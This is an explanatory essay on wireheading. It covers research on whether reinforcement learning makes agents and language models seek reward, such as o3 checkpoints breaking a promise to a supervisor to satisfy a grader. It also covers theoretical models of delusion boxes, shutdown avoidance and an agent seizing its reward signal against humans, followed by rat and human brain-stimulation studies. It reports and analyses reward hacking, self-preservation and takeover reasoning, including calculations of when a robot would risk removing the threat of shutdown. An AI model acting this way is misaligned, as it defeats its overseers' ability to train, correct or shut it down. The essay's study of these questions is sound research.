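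### What do trained agents come to want?

The theorems show what each kind of agent would do, but not which kind training produces. Everitt and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning tends to build agents with a motive to modify themselves, because it optimizes for a high score at every step. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this view confuses the purpose of training with the aims of the trained agent.

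Turner argues that reward mechanically strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and put it in the bin. Later, the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. Turner questions why it would want to press it, since training has never strengthened any thoughts about doing so. The robot can also predict that pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and leave it less interested in rubbish. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, that is a reason to leave the button alone. The robot reasons as a realistic agent does, except that it learned its goal instead of getting it from a designer.

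A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it must eventually select for agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that care about nothing else. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a red object, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting the goal and wanting red things. Some learning methods have been proven to converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores its options thoroughly, which for a person would include trying cocaine.

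Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expected the opposite, because no amount of ordinary experience can rule out the hypothesis that reward itself is what matters. Their agent forms explicit hypotheses about the source of its reward and plans accordingly. Turner wrote about methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without a separate model of reward for planning. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would wirehead. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Whether premise 1 holds may therefore depend on how the agent learns.

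Turner's argument also requires that the agent understand the button before it can press it. Otherwise an accidental press could start a habit, as with the robot's accidental blink, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) illustrates the risk with a small learning agent whose reward worked like an appetite, with a level that the agent could top up for itself. The agent did worse at its task with this signal than with no signal, but a modest penalty for each top-up restored its performance.

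Brains learn partly by planning, so they are a harder test for Turner's view. Steven Byrnes discusses them in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, where he pictures a planner with desires and a simple process that keeps editing those desires to match incoming rewards. The editing process doesn't understand the world. When a reward is larger than expected, it makes whatever the planner is thinking about more desirable. Occasionally that will be the reward signal itself, but more often it will be food or a friend. Byrnes therefore expects only a weak drive to wirehead, in which the agent wants more reward but also wants other things.

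What an agent comes to desire also depends on the order in which it learns things. Suppose a child learns that sweets bring a reward of 1 and comes to expect it. The surprise is then 1 − 1 = 0, and the editing process stops. Years later, the child learns that a certain signal in the brain accompanies the pleasure of eating sweets. This is new information, but the reward is still what the child expected, so the signal does not become desirable in its own right. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

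Byrnes also observes that people object to some changes in their desires and not to others. He prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry and wouldn't mind if that changed, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually stopped him loving his children. People may therefore be realistic about their deepest values and easy-going about the rest, so a single label for the whole person is probably too crude.

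### Evidence from language models

Training could not strengthen thoughts about the button in Turner's robot, because the robot had none. A language model, however, is trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and grades before reinforcement learning begins, so it can easily produce thoughts about how someone will mark its answer, which training could then strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case.

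Training on varied tasks may also favour reasoning about reward, because working out what the grader rewards helps with every task, while a trick for solving mazes helps only with mazes. Turner mentioned this possibility but pointed out that training on many tasks also selects for simply doing them. *Physics of RL* explores the idea in a toy model, where enough task variety makes reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. The model shows that the mechanism could work, but not how strong it is in practice.

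Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for the effect in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Seeking reward and following the developers' intentions lead to the same behaviour when the grader and the developers favour the same thing. To separate the two, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers did not put these claims in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

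Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. With a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate set of coding tests, the models also became more likely to side with the grader over training, while their preferences between other authorities changed little.

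This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care more about what its grader rewards, and it counts against the strong view that learners will come to care only about their tasks. It is weaker evidence for premise 1, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. The models also had no way to set their own reward in these tests.

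Cheating does not prove that a model is seeking reward either. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may learn to skip difficult software tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward. Still, cheating and reward-seeking seem to be connected. When the team tested an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat, it shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

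Whether the agent can see its reward during training seems to matter a great deal. Che and Wu (2026), in *Greed Is Learned*, trained models in a simulated world where a display showed the reward for each action. The models learned to follow the display and kept following it in new settings, at the expense of the real task. When the researchers changed which actions the display rewarded, the models changed their behaviour to match. Some models trained only on harmless money tasks still abandoned safe actions whenever the display showed a reward for unsafe ones, but they went back to acting safely when the researchers hid the display. Models that had never seen the display stayed honest throughout.

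This result fits Turner's account of how reward works, but not his expectation of what it leads to. If an agent can see its reward displayed while it learns, the computations that lead to success will probably include reading that display, and training will strengthen them. An agent may therefore learn to want reward under particular conditions, which designers could partly control.

It is less clear whether later training can remove the tendency to seek reward. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant tentatively concludes that reinforcement learning for capability creates a drive towards reward or high scores, and that safety training undoes or at least masks it. The reply is that the drive has "definitely not" completely gone.

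Language models may also have an internal signal that resembles reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports that models have an internal estimate of how well they are doing relative to their goals, even before reinforcement learning. The researchers trained several models in a maze and identified the internal pattern that went with punishment. When they activated this pattern in unrelated tasks, the models gave negative reports about themselves. This suggests that a model with access to its own workings would have a signal to tamper with, though it is not evidence that the model would want to.

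Even an AI that learns to care about its training might not care about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes AIs that want training to reinforce their actions, or that want developers to deploy them and don't care how much reward they get. Like a desire for reward, these motives are simple goals that fit a wide range of training tasks, so they could arise for the same reasons. But they would lead to different choices about self-modification. An AI that wanted only deployment would gain nothing by writing a high reward score into its own memory, unless its developers used that score to decide which model to deploy.

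## Would an agent that controls its reward stop acting, or fight to keep it?

According to the hedonic recursion argument, an agent that controls its own reward would do nothing in particular. Many writers on AI safety expect the same agent to be dangerous, because it would protect its reward from anyone who might cut it off. Both predictions start from the parcel robot, which gets a reward of 1 whatever it does but may still have a motive to stay switched on.

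### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau began with the step before this one, in which the agent takes control of its reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, they imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box first, and each action has two parts:

action = (program for the box, act in the world)

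The program initially passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program and so choose what it sees next. The reference entry *Delusion Box* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan like AIXI. Each agent considers every computable world that fits its experience, which no real computer could do. The agents differ mainly in what they value.

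| Agent | What it values | Uses the box? | What it must fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward | Yes | The reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal | Yes | Those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Guessing its next observation correctly | Yes | All its observations |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out worlds it had thought possible | Not consistently | Nothing |

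The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show a reward of 1. It has to believe that the box exists, but it need not be certain. If it expects an average reward of r̄ from ordinary behaviour, it will use the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes

1/(2 − r̄)

For a parcel robot that earns 0.6 a step, this is about 71%. The robot would probably try the box sooner, because the calculation assumes the worst case if there is no box, where the attempt earns nothing and ordinary behaviour earns a perfect reward.

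The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal only once, and the value of reaching it halves with every step of delay. Even a 1 in 512 chance of faking success in one step would be enough to make it try the box instead of working for ten steps. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something monotonous, which it can predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box, because it can't fake new knowledge.

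The three agents that use the box all value something about their own observations. Even the goal-seeking agent's goal is a pattern in what it sees, so the comparison doesn't include an agent that cares whether parcels really arrive. Hibbard's reply, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, instead defines utility over the agent's model of the world. Ring and Orseau present their results as arguments and give proofs only where they could.

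### From reward to survival

Using the box carries no risk for these agents, because nothing can harm them. Ring and Orseau then let the world read and overwrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the program can only be the original agent or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward.

The original agent sets the box to give it a reward of 1, but it gets that reward only while its program is intact. If something turns it into the simpleton, its reward falls to 0. Ring and Orseau compare it with a survival agent, which values only keeping its original program and scores 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The two agents score any given future identically, so the same behaviour is best for both, and the reward-seeking agent acts as if it valued only survival even though it wasn't built to value survival.

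The agent can do this because it fakes only its reward and still sees the rest of the world, including any threats. The prediction-seeking agent is worse off because it has to look at the world to notice danger, and each time it looks, it may see something it failed to predict.

A survival agent does not have to be aggressive. Ring and Orseau describe a world where one action deletes the agent's program for a single step. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never tries that action again, even if the action has since become harmless. They also suggest that a goal-seeking agent might protect itself by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Their argument implies that the agent has a motive to protect itself, but the best method would depend on the circumstances.

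The result depends on the simpleton getting no reward. The companion paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), considers the opposite case. In a thought experiment that Orseau and Ring call the Simpleton Gambit, a trusted scientist offers an operation that brings eternal happiness but leaves the patient as intelligent as a stone. The operation has a small chance of going wrong. Both papers open the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011).

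The reward-seeking agent accepts the offer once the probability that it is genuine reaches the same threshold as before, 1/(2 − r̄). The agent then sits idle forever. The survival agent refuses because the operation would change its program. So the reward-seeking agent protects its intelligence only when it needs that intelligence to get reward. If it already expected a reward of 1 at every step, the threshold would be 100% and it would gain nothing from the operation.

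Orseau and Ring conclude that no reward-seeking agent can respond perfectly to such offers in every world. An agent that always refuses will miss a genuine offer, while one that ever accepts may fall for a trick and, as a simpleton, be unable to do anything about it.

### Why full reward can leave one motive

Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of 1 at every step while it runs and 0 after shutdown. At each step there is a probability p that someone will shut it down before the next. A reward k steps away is then worth γᵏ(1 − p)ᵏ, where (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that the robot is still running to receive it. The total is

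V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1% risk at each step, this comes to 9.17, compared with 10 if there were no risk, so the threat reduces the robot's total by about 8%. With a discount factor of 0.999, the same threat reduces the total by 91%, from 1,000 to 91.

This difference affects how much risk the robot would take to make itself safe. Suppose it can make one attempt to remove the threat permanently, and failure means immediate shutdown. The impatient robot would try only if the chance of failure were below about 8%, while the patient one would try even if that chance were 90%. The same calculation applies to peaceful offers. If people promised never to shut the patient robot down as long as it gave up all means of defending itself, it would gain by accepting even if it thought the promise had only a 10% chance of holding.

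Building defences might instead take time, during which the robot would get no reward and still face the 1% risk. The patient robot would accept up to 216 steps without reward, while the impatient one would not accept any.

But a robot that gets a reward of 1 whatever it does gives up no reward by building defences. Before the edit, working on locks and spare batteries took time away from the parcels. Afterwards, no other activity earns more reward, so even the impatient robot has a reason to defend itself, however small the gain.

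### The argument that the agent would take over

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that such an agent would come into conflict with people. They imagine a box whose screen shows how well the world is going, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the screen and sends the number to the agent as its reward. From ordinary experience, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the screen itself or only on what the camera sees, but it could find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward rose, it would know that it could get reward just by controlling what the camera sees.

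They reach their conclusion from six assumptions, which amount to the following:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its world works, including where its reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the idea that the signal itself is what matters.
4. It can test this idea cheaply.
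5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent learns it can get reward by interfering with the signal. The last two imply that it can probably take lasting control of the signal and stop people from taking it back. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it would probably do so, with catastrophic consequences. Keeping people from interfering may require force, and the agent could always make its reward a little safer by using more energy, including energy that people need to grow food.

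In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying such an agent would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". In a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen divides up the possible futures, assigns probabilities to the assumptions and argues that the chance of such a catastrophe is above 35%.

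The claim about energy is open to question. For the patient robot, cutting the risk from 1% a step to 0.1% raises the value of its future from 91 to 500. Cutting it to 0.01% raises the value to 909, and another tenfold cut raises it to 990. After that, even perfect safety would add only 10. A perfect maximiser would still want those last 10, but an agent that ignored gains of 1% or less would stop there, though it might already have done a great deal of damage.

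The argument also depends heavily on the fifth assumption. Being unable to prove a feat impossible is weak evidence that a particular agent could achieve it, especially when people are trying to stop the agent.

The most discussed objection, from Turner, is that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. Critics of the 2022 paper add that an agent can understand where its reward comes from without pursuing it. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation, and refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen replies that an agent trying to get as much reward as possible will interfere with the signal, whether it wants reward for its own sake or for some other purpose. The critics answer that why the agent wants reward can change what it does. Someone who plays a video game for a high score may have no interest in a score they got by cheating.

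The critics seem right about the video game player, so the argument works only for an agent that wants the reward however it comes. But an agent that doesn't want reward may still want to control it. In a remark included in Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says an AI would probably want control of its reward button to stop training from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. A robot that cared only about clearing up rubbish might lock the button away and never press it. Its operators would lose control of the button, just as they would if the robot had taken it to get reward.

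### When shutdown costs the agent nothing

An agent has no reason to resist shutdown if it gives every future the same value, including futures in which it is off. The chess agent from the previous section changes its utility function to "return 1", but whether it then values every future equally depends on how it adds up utility over time. If it counts only the steps at which it is running, shutdown still reduces the total.

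*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that agents like AIXI treat shutdown as a loss without having any concept of death. Such an agent allows for the possibility that its next observation will never arrive. If it never does, the agent receives no more reward, and Martin and colleagues prove that this has the same effect as entering a state with a reward of 0 forever.

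Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on where its designers set zero on the reward scale. An agent that knows how its world works avoids certain death if all its rewards are positive and seeks death if they are all negative. If 1 is subtracted from each of the parcel robot's original rewards, sorting gives −0.4 a step and idling gives −0.8, so their values are −4 and −8. Sorting is still better than idling, but shutdown is better than both because its value is 0.

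If this robot then took control of a counter that ran from −1 to 0, it could do no better than record 0 at every step. Its total would be 0, the same as for shutdown, so it would have no preference between the two. A robot whose counter ran from 0 to 1 would record 1 at every step, and it would have a reason to stay on because its total would be more than the 0 it would get from shutdown.

| Agent after taking control | No risk of shutdown | 1% risk at each step | Already off |
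|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 while running, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 0 |
| Reward 1 while running, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 9.17 | 0 |
| Reward 1 while running, γ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward 0 while running, any γ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility 1 at every step, running or off, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that an agent trying to destroy itself would also be dangerous, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to do so.

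An agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the current step. It has no reason to prepare for a possible later shutdown, although it might still block someone's hand if that protected the reward it was about to get. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes a design, BoMAI, that relies partly on this kind of short-sightedness. Cohen and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, because it concerns agents that plan over the long term.

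### What else affects the outcome

An agent with a lot to lose may still do nothing if it thinks the danger is small. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI becomes steadily more confident that it is safe, whatever the true risk. Suppose the robot starts out giving equal probability to two hypotheses that differ only in its own risk of shutdown, which is 1% at each step in one and zero in the other. After surviving 500 steps, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of less than 1%. Seeing other robots shut down makes no difference, because both hypotheses predict that equally well. Only its own shutdown could count as evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the robot can't learn from that because it would no longer be running.

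This false confidence applies only to risks that the agent has taken. If it has always kept away from a cliff, it may go on believing that the fall would kill it. Similarly, a robot that has always guarded its off switch never learns whether it needed to, so it may go on guarding it.

Agents that learn from experience may also ignore interference altogether. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* summarises a paper by Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt about agents whose actions a supervisor can override. Some standard learning methods ignore the overrides, so the agents they produce don't learn to resist them. Such an agent could have full control of its reward and a long future to lose, and still let its supervisor intervene.

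An agent that does see the threat has to consider how people will react. The operator of a parcel robot is likely to shut it down if it stops sorting parcels, and even more likely to if it barricades the door. Suppose the risk of shutdown at each step is 1% if the robot idles and 0.1% if it sorts. For the patient robot, idling is worth 91 and sorting is worth 500, even though both bring a reward of 1 at each step. The robot does best to keep sorting, unless it finds a defence that is safer than keeping its operator happy.

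## What happens when animals and people can stimulate their own reward system?

The parcel robot is imaginary, but since the 1950s researchers have given rats, mice and a few people a switch that acts directly on the brain's reward system. The 2013 blogger relied on the best-known of these experiments. The experiments mainly test two premises. The first is that self-given reward requires no effort or sacrifice and does not fade. The second is that nothing else drives the agent.

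### Where the electrode goes

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University. They were studying a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed it. Whenever the rat went to a certain corner of its box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, x-rays suggested that the electrode's tip was in or near the septal area, a region deep in the forebrain, but nobody verified this definitively.

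Olds and Milner then tested 15 rats, each with an electrode in one part of the brain and a lever that switched on the current. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat had three hours with the current available and then 30 minutes with it off, and the researchers counted the 30-second intervals in which it pressed the lever at least once. SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation* reports that the four rats with septal electrodes pressed in 75% to 92% of the intervals while the current was available, and in 6% to 21% while it was off. Two rats with electrodes elsewhere also passed 70%. But seven rats pressed in 11% of the intervals or fewer, and some of these pressed more often once the current was off, as if they disliked the stimulation.

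This measure scores a 30-second period the same whether the rat pressed once or thirty times. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) is the better source for pressing rates. Each press of a pedal gave at most half a second of current, and the rat had to let go and press again to get more. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. The early presses occurred because the pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box.

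| Electrode site | Typical presses per hour |
|---|---|
| No current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just ahead of the hypothalamus | About 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Part of the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |

The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, sex and other basic drives. Olds also describes an attempt to sample the forebrain and midbrain at random with 76 electrodes. Rats worked to get the current at 36 of these sites (fewer than half), avoided it at 11, and were indifferent to it at the other 29.

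Rats quickly learned to stimulate the rewarding sites, and at the best ones they were pressing steadily within a minute or two. They also learned to run a maze for the current. Their first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had received no current that day before these runs, so they must have remembered what was at the end. Even a rat can evidently satisfy the third premise, that the agent knows it can reward itself, with ease.

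### Do the rats press until they die?

Some evidence comes close to the popular story that any rat with a lever that stimulates its reward system will press it until it dies. In a 1956 article that HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces, Olds described a rat that had gone without food for 24 hours. He put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms, and stimulated its brain with electric current halfway down the right arm. The rat always stopped there and never reached the food.

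In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to get from one lever to another. Well-fed rats put up with more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone a day without food accepted for a meal. Olds estimated that the drive for stimulation was sometimes at least twice as strong as a day's hunger.

An experiment that Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy published in 1965 comes closest to the popular story. Their rats could get food for only one hour a day, and during that hour they could also press a second lever for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. The schedule was harsh because a rat that missed its meal could not make up for it later.

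When Olds let rats stimulate themselves around the clock, how much they pressed depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Others with hypothalamic electrodes also continued for as long as they were physically able. But a rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, and only about 1,000 times in total when it had all 24. Olds concluded that stimulation in the forebrain could satisfy a rat, at least for a while, but found no such limit in the hypothalamus.

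In one-hour daily sessions, rats with either kind of electrode usually kept pressing at the same rate throughout testing, which sometimes lasted months. The fourth premise is therefore partly right about rats, since some self-given reward hardly fades. But it is wrong about the effort required, because each press delivers only half a second of current. A rat has to press almost constantly, which leaves no time to eat.

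Unlike animals in self-stimulation experiments, the rats in *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* did not have to press anything. They received current in a major reward pathway continuously for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but their weight settled within one to three weeks and then rose while the current was still on. The paper presents this as refuting the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat.

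That conclusion goes too far, because these rats lost no stimulation by eating, whereas Routtenberg and Lindy's did. A lever is like the edit to the parcel robot that rewards only blinking. Continuous current is more like adding the same amount to every reward, which leaves the robot's preferences unchanged. The rats' recovery is consistent with this, but it is unclear whether the current was still rewarding after six weeks, or whether these rats would have worked for it at all.

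### Stimulation and the other drives

The appeal of electrical brain stimulation may depend on an animal's other drives, so the stimulation doesn't necessarily replace them. Olds found brain sites where rats pressed the lever more when they were hungry, and others where they pressed more when they had more testosterone. One castrated rat worked for a weak current when its testosterone was high, but ignored a current more than three times as strong when its testosterone was low. At the sites where hunger raised the pressing rate, testosterone tended to lower it, and vice versa.

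Olds took this to mean that the brain has partly separate reward systems for food, sex and other needs, and that an electrode may stimulate one of them. If so, a rat with an electrode in the food system gets something like the reward of a meal without the meal. This is still wireheading, but the rat presses the lever because of its ordinary motives.

### Human patients

From the 1950s onward, Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in the brains of patients with schizophrenia, depression, epilepsy and other conditions, and gave some of them a button to stimulate themselves. The most famous, a 24-year-old man known as B-19, pressed his about 1,500 times in one three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. He protested vigorously when the session ended.

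This work was unethical. B-19 was suicidally depressed and had been hospitalized repeatedly, and Heath was also trying to make him heterosexual. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts that Heath tested whether stimulation would encourage B-19 to have sex with a female prostitute. It describes B-19 as consenting, but he was in a poor position to refuse a doctor who treated his sexuality as an illness. The work's scientific value is also limited, because much of what we know about how these patients felt comes from Heath's own descriptions.

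*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a case closer to hedonic recursion. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain, but she found that it also produced erotic sensations. She kept the current at 75% of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength.

At her worst, the woman stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. According to the case report quoted by Mind Hacks, she developed a chronic sore on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. She continued even though the stimulation sometimes disturbed her heart rhythm. In the last two years the report covers, her compulsive use came with frequent anxiety attacks and periods of "virtually complete inactivity".

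The argument predicts her loss of interest in other activities. But at times she begged to have her access to the stimulator limited, then demanded the device back a little later. The parcel robot would never do this, because after its edit it has no motive that counts against blinking. The woman had such motives, but they were too weak or too intermittent to make her stop. It is also hard to tell how much of her inactivity came from a loss of motivation, because Portenoy and colleagues found that the current weakened the left side of her body, dulled sensation there and made her verbal abilities worse.

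Mind Hacks mentions a milder case from 2005, in which a man with Parkinson's disease became fond of switching his electrode on and off because it gave him a "morphine like" sensation. We can't use these reports to estimate how often electrodes have this effect, because there are few of them and doctors publish unusual cases more readily than ordinary ones.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has spent much of his career arguing that someone can press a button 1,500 times without enjoying it. In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) separate wanting, the pull towards a thing, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but they depend on different brain systems, and an electrode may activate one without the other.

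To test this in animals, researchers need a sign of pleasure that doesn't depend on how hard the animal works for a reward. Berridge uses facial expressions. Newborn babies, apes and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Experimenters can put a drop of sugar water straight into a rat's mouth and count how often it licks its lips, even if the rat would never have gone to get the sugar water.

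Evidence from both low and high dopamine levels suggests that dopamine affects wanting a reward more than enjoying it. Rats that have lost about 99% of the dopamine in the relevant circuits will starve unless someone feeds them, yet they lick their lips at sugar as much as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine run faster towards a sweet reward, but Scientific American reports that they lick their lips no more than other mice, and if anything less. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate sweet tastes as pleasant as other people do. People who take cocaine say they want the drug less but enjoy it just as much when researchers block their dopamine.

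Electrodes can also make animals want something more without liking it more. Berridge and a colleague stimulated the hypothalamus in rats, which then ate at least four times as much as usual. The rats' faces showed no extra pleasure, and some of them gaped and shook their heads at sugar as though it were bitter. The BBC's *The science of addiction* describes a later experiment in which Berridge activated the dopamine system of rats that had a small metal rod in their cage, which gave them a shock when they touched it. Ordinary rats learned to avoid the rod after one or two touches, but these rats returned to sniff and nuzzle it again and again, though they probably didn't like it.

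Berridge and Kringelbach reinterpret Heath's cases in this light. They point out that no record quotes B-19 as saying the current felt good. It made him want sex and more current, but it never took the place of sex. Heath himself had concluded, in the abstract of his 1963 report on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, that people will stimulate some regions very frequently "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

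More recent patients, who received electrodes near the same place to treat depression, often couldn't tell whether the current was on. One man noticed no change when doctors switched it on, but he remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral. He visited it the day after his operation. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again, which she had given up twelve years earlier.

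These patients present a problem for hedonic recursion, because the electrical current gave them new reasons to do things. But unlike B-19, they couldn't control the current themselves, so nothing tied their new desire to pressing a button. Much of B-19's desire was directed at pressing his.

Berridge and Kringelbach think that most of the famous electrodes did not produce real pleasure, but they accept that some electrodes may. Heath wrote that B-19 felt "pleasure, alertness, and warmth", and the woman with the thalamic electrode found her sensations pleasurable. An old magazine account in HedWeb's *The Orgasmic Brain* describes another of Heath's patients, who began to giggle when a technician turned on the current without telling her, and said he must be hitting "some goody place". Berridge and Kringelbach themselves treated an amputee for pain in his missing limb, and found that current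 in his brain stem gave him deep feelings of pleasure.

If they are right, compulsive pressing shows only that something has taken control of the system that steers behaviour, not that pleasure has become an end in itself. That is enough for hedonic recursion, which does not require pleasure. But it casts doubt on the usual picture of the blissful addict, and a person who understood this might see much less reason to start pressing the button.

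### When pleasure fades and the pull does not

The distinction also complicates the premise about fading. Fading sent the robot back to work because a single number both measured its reward and determined what it did next. In a brain, the pleasure something gives and the motivation to seek it can change separately. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that repeated drug use may dull the systems that produce pleasure while making the dopamine system more sensitive to anything associated with the drug, so that the user enjoys the drug less but wants it more.

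Direct stimulation can have a similar effect on behaviour. In *Optogenetic mapping of feeding and self-stimulation within the lateral hypothalamus*, researchers modified neurons in rats so that light would activate them, and the rats could switch on the light by touching a spout or going to a certain place. After long experience of the light, rats worked more for it than they had at first, which is the opposite of what tolerance should produce. Satiation protects an agent only if it reduces desire as well as pleasure.

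### When there is something better to do

Olds's box contained little besides a pedal, so the premise that nothing else drives the agent was nearly true by design. Animals can behave differently when they have a good alternative. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, let rats choose between brain stimulation and sugar pellets. Every rat either clearly preferred the sugar or had no preference. Yet when the rats worked for only one kind of reward at a time, stimulation kept them more engaged than pellets did. How hard an animal works for a reward is evidently a poor predictor of whether it would choose that reward over another.

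Drugs that act on the reward system give a similar result. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) offered rats intravenous cocaine or water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. When the rats could have only one, 94% preferred the sweet water, and they made the same choice when the sweetener was ordinary sugar.

A follow-up study, *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured the strength of this preference by making rats work harder for sweet water. Cocaine always took two lever presses, while the number required for sweet water rose to as much as 16 times that, until the rats switched. The study concludes that most rats value cocaine less than sweet water. However, the review *Sugar addiction* finds that animals' motivation for sugar generally looks weaker than their motivation for cocaine or heroin when researchers measure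 how hard they will work for each. Saccharin is also an imperfect example of a healthy alternative to artificial reward, because it gives a rat the taste of sugar without the energy. A rat that prefers it to cocaine is still choosing an artificial reward, although it has to drink to get it.

Animals also differ in whether they keep stimulating themselves when they are punished for it. *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* describes mice that could activate a group of reward neurons with a laser by putting their heads into a drinking port. They did this often, even when the port offered only a bitter liquid. But when the lick that turned on the laser also triggered an unavoidable puff of air, they stimulated themselves no more than mice whose neurons did not respond to the laser.

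Mice were harder to discourage in another study, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018). Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons, then added electric shocks to the feet. About 60% of the mice kept pressing, and the rest largely gave up. The mice had similar genes and went through the same experiment, so small differences between their brains may determine which ones become compulsive. The two mouse studies used different neurons and different punishments, so comparing their results is a poor way to judge which reward is stronger.

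### Which premises survive

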